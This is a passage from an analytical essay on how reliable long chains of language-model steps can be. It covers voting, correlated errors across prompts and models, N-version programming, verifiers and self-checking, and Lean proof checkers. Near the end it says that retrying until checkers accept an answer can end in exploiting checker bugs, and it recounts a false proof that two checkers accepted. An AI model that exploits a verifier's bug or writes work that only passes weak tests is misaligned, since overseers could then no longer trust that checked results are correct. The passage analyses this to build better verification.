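To estimate F for a long chain, one can run the model twice on a random sample of steps with known answers and count collisions, which are steps where both attempts are wrong. If a large vote settles on a wrong answer at some step, each attempt at that step is wrong at least half the time, so both are wrong at least a quarter of the time. The collision rate c is therefore at least F/4.

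The chance of seeing no collisions in n test steps is (1 − c)^n, or about e^(−cn). It falls to 5% when cn is about 3. A test without collisions therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that c is below 3/n, and so

F ≤ 12/n.

The calibration for the Towers of Hanoi run had no collisions in 10,000 steps. By this calculation, F could still have been 0.12%, or 1,200 fatal steps in a million. The run succeeded, so the true number was far lower, but the calibration couldn't have shown that in advance.

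Now suppose a chain of L steps must succeed with probability s. Even with unlimited votes, its chance of success is about e^(−FL), so F must be at most ln(1/s)/L. Combining this with the bound from the test gives

n ≥ 12L / ln(1/s).

To guarantee a 50% chance of success, the test needs about 17 times as many steps as the chain. A test with the same number of steps as the chain would guarantee only about a six-in-a-million chance of success.

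The test takes fewer calls if the tester calls the model once at each step and resamples heavily only where that call was wrong. At a fatal step, the first call is wrong at least half the time, so the 12 in the formula becomes 6. It would become 3 if the tester knew the model's most common answer at every test step.

| Test method | Test steps per chain step, for 50% success | For 95% success |
|---|---|---|
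| Two calls at every step | 17 | 234 |
| One call, then resampling where it was wrong | 9 | 117 |
| Most common answer known exactly | 4.3 | 58 |

Every entry is above 1, so certifying a chain by random sampling takes more test steps than the chain contains. Large tests also produce harmless collisions. If every step fails independently 0.1% of the time, 17 million test steps will produce about 17 of them. The tester must resample those steps to learn whether a vote would fail there.

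The calculation also assumes that the test steps resemble those in the real chain and that someone knows the right answers. Both conditions were easy to meet for a puzzle with a known solution. In ordinary work, finding the right answers may take as much work as doing the job. Knowing what makes steps hard would help more than a larger random sample. In Checkers Jumping, for example, a tester could concentrate on boards with long runs of the same letter.

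### Simple steps and hard questions

Errors on simple steps are often lapses that don't recur. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, had 12 models handle aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, running each model three times on each of 73 tasks. The three runs gave mixed results for 30.6% of model-task pairs. Depending on the model, 44% to 89% of the required steps left out in one run were carried out in another run of the same task. Combining runs could recover some of these steps, but a majority vote would do so only if the model performed the step in most runs.

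Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed cockpit runs from four models. In 54.4% of them, they found unexplained inconsistency, such as omitting a step that the model had performed elsewhere. In 39.1%, the model gave a mistaken reason for departing from the aircraft's handbook, such as leaving a standby battery off because switching it off had been part of the fire procedure. A model that makes an error for a plausible-sounding reason is likely to repeat it, so voting should help less with such errors.

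The table compares results on simple steps with those on harder questions. The studies measured different things, so only the broad contrast is meaningful.

| Study | Setting | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyerson and colleagues | One move in Towers of Hanoi | Steps wrong in both of two attempts | 0 of 10,000 |
| Pushkin and Abbe | One move in Checkers Jumping, o4-mini, 12 or more checkers per side | Steps wrong more than half the time | A handful per puzzle |
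| Yuan and colleagues | Cockpit procedures | Omitted steps performed in another run | 44–89% |
| Chen and colleagues | Plans with several tools, Qwen3.5-9B | Tasks on which a vote of 34 was wrong | 30% |
| Althoubi | Maths and multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 | Problems with under half the answers right, reasoning off and on | 37% and 14% |
| Bahuguna | Graduate-level science, two small models | Questions on which a vote of 64 was wrong | 63% and 69% |
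| Tan and colleagues | Factual questions | Chance that semantic entropy ranks a self-consistent error as less certain than a right answer | 46% |

On hard questions, shared errors are common enough that even a short chain is likely to fail. If F is 12%, the rough estimate for Qwen3 with reasoning, a chain of such questions would have less than a 50% chance of completing six steps, even with unlimited voting. Shared errors can be thousands of times rarer on simple steps, though Checkers Jumping is an exception.

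## Whether different prompts and different models fail differently

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a hard question, asking it again in the same way doesn't help. Changing something between attempts, such as the prompt or the model, may allow one attempt to succeed at a step where another failed. Each kind of change can only make errors differ between attempts if it affects what causes them.

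| What changes between attempts | Errors it could scatter | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Slips where the model was close to the right answer | Answers the model strongly prefers |
| Wording of the prompt | Misreadings that one phrasing or layout triggers | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Assigned strategy | Mistakes tied to one line of reasoning | Tempting wrong answers that several lines of reasoning reach |
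| Programming language | Mistakes tied to one language's arithmetic or libraries | Wrong algorithms |
| Model | Quirks of one model's training | Mistakes that are common in everyone's training data |

None of these changes resolves an ambiguity in the task itself, as long as every attempt starts from the same description.

Temperature has the narrowest effect. It changes the gaps between the probabilities of possible next words, but never which word ranks first. The most common final answer can still change, because many chains of reasoning may lead to the same answer, but a model that strongly favors a wrong answer will usually still give it.

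### Programs by separate teams

Software engineers tried to make redundant programs fail differently long before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Running three copies of one program protects only against hardware faults, since all three contain the same mistakes. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned signals red if its two programs disagreed.

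The calculations behind multi-version programming assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. For a simple missile-defence task, each student wrote a Pascal program that takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

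Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification, whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had exposed.

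Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion was fairly mild, that the method might still work but that a calculation assuming independence could overstate its reliability.

### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a reason to expect this result. Imagine all the programs that a team might write for a task, some more likely than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program drawn from this collection fails on input x. It corresponds to the latent error rate q of a resampled model call, and it leads to shared failures in the same way. The probability that two independently drawn programs both fail on a random input is

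average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

A calculation that assumes independence leaves out the variance, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Even if the teams work in complete isolation, their programs will therefore fail together more often than that calculation predicts.

Two programs can fail together much more often than independence predicts. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Nearly all of these failures come from two kinds of input, one on which 60% of possible programs fail and another on which 70% fail. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the example they both fail on 0.37%, so the second program succeeds on only about a third of the inputs where the first fails.

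Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that must work differently, for example in different languages, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Methods A and B then have separate difficulty functions, and the probability that a program from each fails on the same input is

average of θ_A · θ_B = (average of θ_A) · (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

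The covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

A mixed pair of programs, one from method A and one from method B, fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair. Let θ_A and θ_B be the fractions of each method's programs that fail on a given input. The square (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so θ_A · θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B². But a mixed pair can fail together more often than the better of the two unmixed pairs. If 10% of A's programs and 90% of B's fail on a hard input, two A programs both fail on it 1% of the time, while a mixed pair does so 9% of the time.

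### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models have made extra programs cheap to write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. The study used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, 12 produced no usable file, five crashed and four gave wrong outputs. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to fix a rejected program.

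On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had each failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of 158 such pairs from different agent systems.

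Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct check uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no obtuse angle. But if the points lie almost on a line, the circumcircle can be enormous, even though a circle with the longest side as its diameter would contain them all. The specification was clear on this point, but its ambiguity about how to measure angles caused a smaller group of failures.

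Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups never failed. But the worst 5% of groups each failed on 419 inputs.

The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A vote of three would then be wrong on all 419 whenever at least two of its members were among the 18. That is true of 5,406 groups, or 31% of all possible groups of three, and these would account for nearly all of the average of 131 inputs that a vote of three still gets wrong.

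Voting was useful, reducing failures by a factor of three, although the failures were far from independent. If they had been independent, voting would have reduced them by a factor of more than a thousand, and the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million. Voting removed mistakes that only one member of a group had made, but it left the circumcircle mistake wherever two members had made it.

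Much of the improvement also came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and caused 56% of all failures. The other programs averaged 173 failures each. All 11 programs from OpenAI Codex that passed the acceptance tests handled all one million inputs correctly, so any three of them would have beaten the average mixed group.

The 1986 programs show a similar pattern. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably worse than some single programs.

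Shared mistakes put a hard limit on how long a chain can run reliably. If every step gave a group with the 419 shared failures a new random input, the chain would have a 50% chance of reaching about 1,650 steps without a shared failure.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Different models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of different models on multiple-choice questions. In one data set, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In another, with 349 models and up to ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

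Models from the same company agreed more often, but in the first data set this added only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Using better models may therefore make a vote among different models less diverse.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the correct answer and be scored as making the same mistake. Tempting wrong options and shared training data could also lead models to the same wrong answers, and agreement rates alone can't distinguish these causes.

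In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a panel of nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 sentence pairs, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so by the formula for effective sample size, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

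Choosing one model per family didn't help. The seven best models from different families were equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes, and each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for steps with clear answers. Kohli counts the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, on questions where people often disagree, so some of the shared "errors" are reasonable readings. The panel also did better than its average member, which was right about 67.5% of the time. It was therefore a sensible choice for anyone without labelled test questions to identify the best member.

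The majority vote of a larger panel also scored lower than the panel's best member on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

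Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's loss to correlated errors, but unequal accuracy must also have contributed. The weakest model scored 0.577, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. Changing the models could not have prevented some of the shared failures, such as those on questions about a document that the prompt didn't include.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

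### Different instructions for the same model

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than adding models, and it has a precedent in ordinary software. Ammann and Knight took programs from the 1986 experiment, found inputs on which they failed, and ran them again with slightly altered inputs. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the chance of failing again ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mistake. A program that fails only at an exact boundary value will work once the input changes slightly, but one with the wrong algorithm will usually fail again.

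Changing the prompt prevents only some language model errors. In Checkers Jumping, starting a few moves earlier helped o4-mini because its errors depended on the board it had to copy. On harder questions, errors more often come from a gap in knowledge or a faulty argument, which rewording doesn't fix. Kohli found that rewording the prompt or raising the temperature for all nine judges hardly changed the correlation between them. But every judge got the same new prompt, so this didn't test the effect of using different prompts within a panel.

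Nitarach (2026) tested this in *Model Capability Dominates*, using 50 problems from a mathematics competition at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system attempted each problem up to eight times with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, then took a vote that gave slightly more weight to confident answers. In the standard version, all attempts had the same prompt. In the mixed versions, some attempts had prompts to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and recall standard techniques for it.

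| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt for all | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| Five standard, three with other strategies | 40 |
| Three standard, five with other strategies | 40 |
| Two standard, six with other strategies | 38 |
| Small cases first for all | 37 |
| Work backwards for all | 39 |
| Classify the problem for all | 36 |

Nitarach's data show that diversity didn't help, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that it made the results worse. The three mixes average 39.3, the same as the standard prompt. Each mix was run once, and the standard prompt's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 between runs.

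Nitarach's explanation is that assigning a strategy may make errors less alike, but also makes each attempt less accurate if the strategy is worse than the one the model would have chosen. The scores support the point about accuracy, since all three strategies scored below the standard average when used alone, though each was run only once. One run can be misleading. Another strategy, in which the model wrote code first, scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34.

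Another part of the explanation is that a temperature of 1.0 already varied the attempts enough. If so, mixing prompts should help more at a low temperature, but at 0.5 an equal mix of the four prompts scored 36, while the standard prompt alone scored 38. Nitarach also reports negative correlations between attempts as evidence that there was nothing left to gain. But the formula used always gives −1/(N − 1) when a problem's N attempts include both right and wrong answers, so it can't show how correlated the errors were.

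### When mixing models helps

A vote that mixes models can outperform each of them if they have trouble with different steps. Suppose a very large vote between two possible answers takes half its votes from model A and half from model B. The share of wrong votes at each step will be close to the average of the two models' error rates at that step, and the vote is wrong if this average is above one half.

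| A's error rate at the step | B's error rate | Vote of A alone | Mixed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | Wrong | Right (40% of votes wrong) |
| 20% | 90% | Right | Wrong (55% of votes wrong) |
| 70% | 80% | Wrong | Wrong (75% of votes wrong) |

Adding B makes the vote right on the first step, makes it wrong on the second and leaves the third unchanged. It therefore lowers F, the failure rate of an unlimited vote, only if it corrects the vote on more steps than it makes wrong. A weak model can differ from A on many steps and still raise F, because most of the differences are its own mistakes.

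With more than two possible answers, mixing models can also fix a step that voting with either model alone would get wrong. Suppose each model gives the right answer 40% of the time, but A otherwise gives one wrong answer and B another. With equal numbers of votes from each, the right answer gets 40% and each wrong answer gets 30%, so the right answer wins. The high agreement that Kim and colleagues measured suggests that models often give the same wrong answer, which makes such repairs less common.

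Turkmen and colleagues tested how to choose models for a vote, using medical questions and general-knowledge questions that they had turned into true-or-false statements. Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most new information about the truth, given the answers of the models already chosen. They compared this with choosing the most accurate models regardless of overlap, and with a rule that penalises models for resembling those already chosen.

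On the medical questions, the five most accurate models had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 16.3% for the five that the method chose. Four of the five most accurate were from OpenAI, while the method chose two from OpenAI and one each from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemini families. On the general-knowledge questions, the best choice of six models had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

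The rule that penalised similarity between models did worse on the medical questions, levelling off at about 17.3%. It had added models such as GPT-4.1-nano, which was 66.8% accurate, while the method's third choice, Qwen3-235B, was 77.4% accurate. Diversity helped only when the models that provided it were also strong.

The mixture improved on the best single model by less than one percentage point. That model had an error rate of about 16.9% on the medical questions and 15.0% on the others. The mixture also needed labelled data, because the votes didn't count equally. Turkmen and colleagues decided each new case by how often the same pattern of answers had gone with a true statement. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, about as many as there were labelled statements. With all 13 models, the error rate rose to about 17.1%, worse than the best model alone.

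Mixing models may help more when there is a way to recognise a right answer, because then only one model has to succeed. Ron and colleagues cite work by Kodati and colleagues in which drawing candidate programs from several models solved more programming problems than drawing them all from one.

The steps that all the models get wrong in the same way limit how far mixing can extend a chain. Suppose model A's vote fails on a fraction F of steps, and on a fraction s of those, model B is also more likely to give A's wrong answer than the right one. An equal mixture still fails on all of these shared steps, so its failure rate is at least sF, and the chain can become at most 1/s times as long. If the models share half of A's bad steps, mixing can at best double the chain's length. To make the chain a thousand times as long, they could share at most one in a thousand of A's bad steps.

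A designer can estimate s by running the candidate models only on steps where A's vote is wrong. The designer then needs to test the most promising candidate on ordinary steps to find out how many it would spoil.

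## Checking answers instead of counting them

Voting selects the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. A verifier checks each answer separately, so it can pick a correct answer that only one attempt in ten produced. In the disaster-planning experiment by Chen and colleagues, a perfect verifier would have recovered every correct plan that lost the vote.

Real verifiers accept some wrong answers, and how much a verifier helps depends on which wrong answers it accepts. A model that checks its own work may overlook the same thing when it answers and again when it checks.

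### One check and one retry

Suppose a system attempts a step, checks the answer, and tries again if the check rejects it. It uses the second answer without checking it. Let e be the chance that the first attempt is wrong, q the share of wrong answers that the check catches, and r the chance that the retry is wrong given that the first attempt failed.

The step can then fail in two ways. The check misses a wrong answer with probability e(1 − q), or it catches one and the retry fails too, with probability e·q·r. The total is

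e(1 − q) + e·q·r.

Suppose a first attempt is wrong 5% of the time (e = 0.05) and a check catches 90% of errors (q = 0.9). If the verifier misses 30% of the errors because it shares the model's blind spots, and still catches 90% of the rest, q drops to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The retry can also share the first attempt's weaknesses. If errors on the two attempts have correlation ρ, the probability that the retry is wrong when the first attempt was wrong is r = e + ρ(1 − e). This is 5% when the attempts are independent and 50% when ρ is about 0.47.

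| Errors caught (q) | Retry's error rate (r) | Error rate after check and retry | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 5% | 14 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.7% | 95 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.8% | 25 |
| 63% | 5% | 2.0% | 34 |
| 63% | 50% | 3.4% | 20 |

The check and retry remove six-sevenths of the errors when there are no shared weaknesses, but less than a third when both kinds of shared weakness are present. Even a check that caught every error would leave an error rate of 2.5% if half the retries failed, because the system never checks the second answer.

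The formula also assumes that the check never rejects a right answer. If it rejects a share d of them, wrong answers replace some of the right ones, which adds d·e·(1 − r) to the error rate. The increase is only a quarter of a percentage point when d is 10% and r is 50%.

### Resampling until an answer passes

The system can also check every retry and keep drawing until the verifier accepts something. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Each attempt ends the search with a right answer with probability p·t and with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)·f. Otherwise the system draws again under the same odds. The chance that the search ends with a right answer is therefore the first of these probabilities divided by their sum:

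p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Retries make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't reduce f. Retrying with a verifier can still work much better than voting. At a step where the model is right 30% of the time and otherwise repeats one wrong answer, a large vote almost always fails. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises the chance of success to 66%, after 2.4 attempts on average. If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the chance is 97%.

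A long chain needs a far smaller f. If a model is right 95% of the time, a 50% chance of completing a million steps requires a verifier that is about 76,000 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) introduced this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on short programming tasks. They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's own tests, then ran the accepted programs on a much larger hidden set of tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

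Weaker models wrote more programs of this kind. For some of these models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of retries could make them as accurate as one GPT-4o attempt.

Extra attempts could even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues scored each right program as a gain of one, each accepted wrong program as a loss, and giving up as zero. When the loss was four times the gain, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. Easy tasks end after a few attempts, so late acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low. With the verifier above that accepts 20% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right 98% of the time when p is 90%, but only 19% of the time when p is 5%.

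Later work confirmed and extended this limit. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) subtracted p from the formula to get the "verifier gain", the most that unlimited resampling can add. They ran the procedure with up to ten attempts for 144 solver-verifier pairs, and the predicted gains closely tracked the real ones. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read math solutions with correct final answers. Some of the solutions used faulty reasoning, and drawing more samples didn't make this less common. Checking only the final answer would let these solutions through, which matters if the next step relies on the reasoning.

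### How models judge their own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of shared blind spots. Six small open-weight models answered questions about scans and other medical images, then each judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was to all the judges. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

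The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. By the retry formula, one round would repair at most about 6% of wrong answers, since the check catches 29% of errors and at most 21% of retries fix them. When Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of checking and revising, the models corrected between 1.5% and 5.9% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

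These models were small, and medical images are unusually hard for them to check. Their false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images.

The same pattern appears in text, but it is milder. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The gain from using a verifier was largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked itself. The gain also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

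Besides favouritism, another possible reason is that many reasoning models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. The errors left in a Qwen3 solution have usually survived one check by Qwen3, so a second check by the same model is less likely to catch them.

A strong model's errors can be hard for every verifier to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that verifiers rejected a much smaller share of strong models' wrong answers than of weak models' wrong answers. In some cases GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a verifier than a 7-billion-parameter model, because neither helped much. Improving the solver therefore lowers e but may also lower q.

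*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 1,860 steps from olympiad proofs written by leading models of that year. Mathematicians had graded the steps by hand. Weak verifiers approved nearly every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's proofs than in any other model's, so Gemini's poor results on its own proofs may be due to subtler errors rather than a bias towards itself.

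Voting among checks had the same problem as voting among answers. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote of up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single verdict. Letting the model reason longer raised its score from 60 to 71, on a scale that rewards both accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones.

All three models that wrote the proofs judged steps correctly more often than they wrote them correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. Beating the solver's accuracy is a low standard, though, because a verifier can match it by approving every step.

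### Giving the same model something new to look at

A model can still usefully check its own work if the check uses information that the original attempt didn't. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this on long office tasks that end in a report, a spreadsheet or a program. The same model makes ten attempts and then checks them, with access to the source files but no answer key.

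One call looks for claims on which the attempts differ and searches the files for evidence that settles them. A second call tries to refute the claims that all the attempts share. A third call, which sees the findings but not the earlier conversations, chooses the best attempt and lists corrections.

In the paper's example, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts report 100 million dollars from draft accounts, and a third reports 120 million dollars from the final accounts. The first checker finds that the final accounts replaced the draft, so the minority answer has the right amount. The second checker looks up the currency and finds that all three attempts should have used euros. A majority vote would have got both the amount and the currency wrong.

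The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with file access but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing one attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, according to the benchmark's grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

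Voting gained less than one point, while the full procedure gained 6.2 and 6.4 points. But choosing an attempt achieved less than a third of the gain possible with perfect choices, and the final scores are still far too low for steps in a long chain.

On one benchmark, when ten attempts by Opus disagreed about a claim, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Choosing one attempt added 6.1 points on tasks with disputed answers and 0.6 points on tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer.

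Even when all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. The call that tries to refute shared claims never rejected a correct one, but it missed many errors. In about 70% of the misses, it had recomputed a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step.

Telling the verifier where to look made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues let the model write its own checklists from past failures and the grader's comments. On new tasks from the same benchmark, these raised the score by 11.0 points over using no checklists. One checklist had the verifier read the years in a growth-rate label and check that the formula used the matching columns.

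Jin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using narrower questions. Their test reduces the difference between an accepted answer and a rival to one visible detail. A new model call reports only that detail, without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule then decides whether the accepted answer stands. The test overturned 23.9% of the accepted answers that were wrong and 12.1% of those that were right.

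Such a check works best when errors are common. If only 5% of accepted answers were wrong, the check would reject about 12 wrong answers and 115 right ones out of every 1,000. That is tolerable if a rejection leads to another attempt, but not if it leads to adopting the rival answer.

### Checks that don't rely on the model's judgement

Ordinary code can also check answers. A program that adds up a column again, or tests whether a move obeys the rules of a puzzle, doesn't misread a question the way a language model does. At the hardest step of the Towers of Hanoi run, a few lines of code could have rejected both wrong answers, however often the model repeated them.

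Tests can also miss errors. A test suite gives the same program the same verdict every time, so for any particular wrong program f is either zero or one. If the model keeps writing a wrong program that passes, rerunning the tests can't help. In the coding-agent experiment, the 200 acceptance tests passed many programs that shared the same geometric mistake. A model that writes its own tests can build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

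Proof assistants come closest to an f of zero. These programs check a mathematical proof down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each part of a proof written in Lean's formal language. When the kernel rejects a wrong argument, the only loss is the time it takes to write another.

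People once had to translate proofs into such languages by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

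According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the final theorems depend on 1,484,729 definitions and smaller results, some of them from Lean's existing library. If a model had written that many pieces with no check, it would have needed an error rate below one in two million per piece to have an even chance of making no mistakes. Because Lean's kernel checks every piece, a high error rate only makes the proof slower to find. The chain is longer than the Towers of Hanoi run, and its reliability doesn't depend on the right answer being the most common one.

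Checking was also quick. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

The next day, the developers and users of Lean certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that they had confirmed:

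- The formal statement of the hypothesis was the right one.
- The code compiled, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem at the end was exactly that statement, which two separate tools confirmed.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

They ran the checkers on a plain export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the 17 million lines couldn't interfere.

### When two checkers accept a false proof

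The fourth condition is there because checkers have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one always leads to 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, both accepted the disproof.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel skipped one check. Nanoda performed that check, but the version used was a week out of date and skipped a different one. The false proof exploited the kernel's missing check with an expression that nanoda also accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

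The failures of the kernel and nanoda would have looked independent on ordinary proofs, since hardly any proof triggers either bug. The problem came from a single proof that exploited both. Any system that retries until its checkers accept an answer is searching for anything that passes, including answers that exploit a bug, whether or not anyone intends this. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

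Specialists disagree about the value of a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which a second checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. De Moura thinks a second checker still helps, because the false proof in this case needed two different bugs and an up-to-date version of the checker nanoda would have rejected it.

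Since then, Lean's developers have added a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. That rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into a running program. A second version, con-ron, uses a different language and compiler, so the two are unlikely to be affected by the same compiler bug. Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

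### Proving the wrong statement

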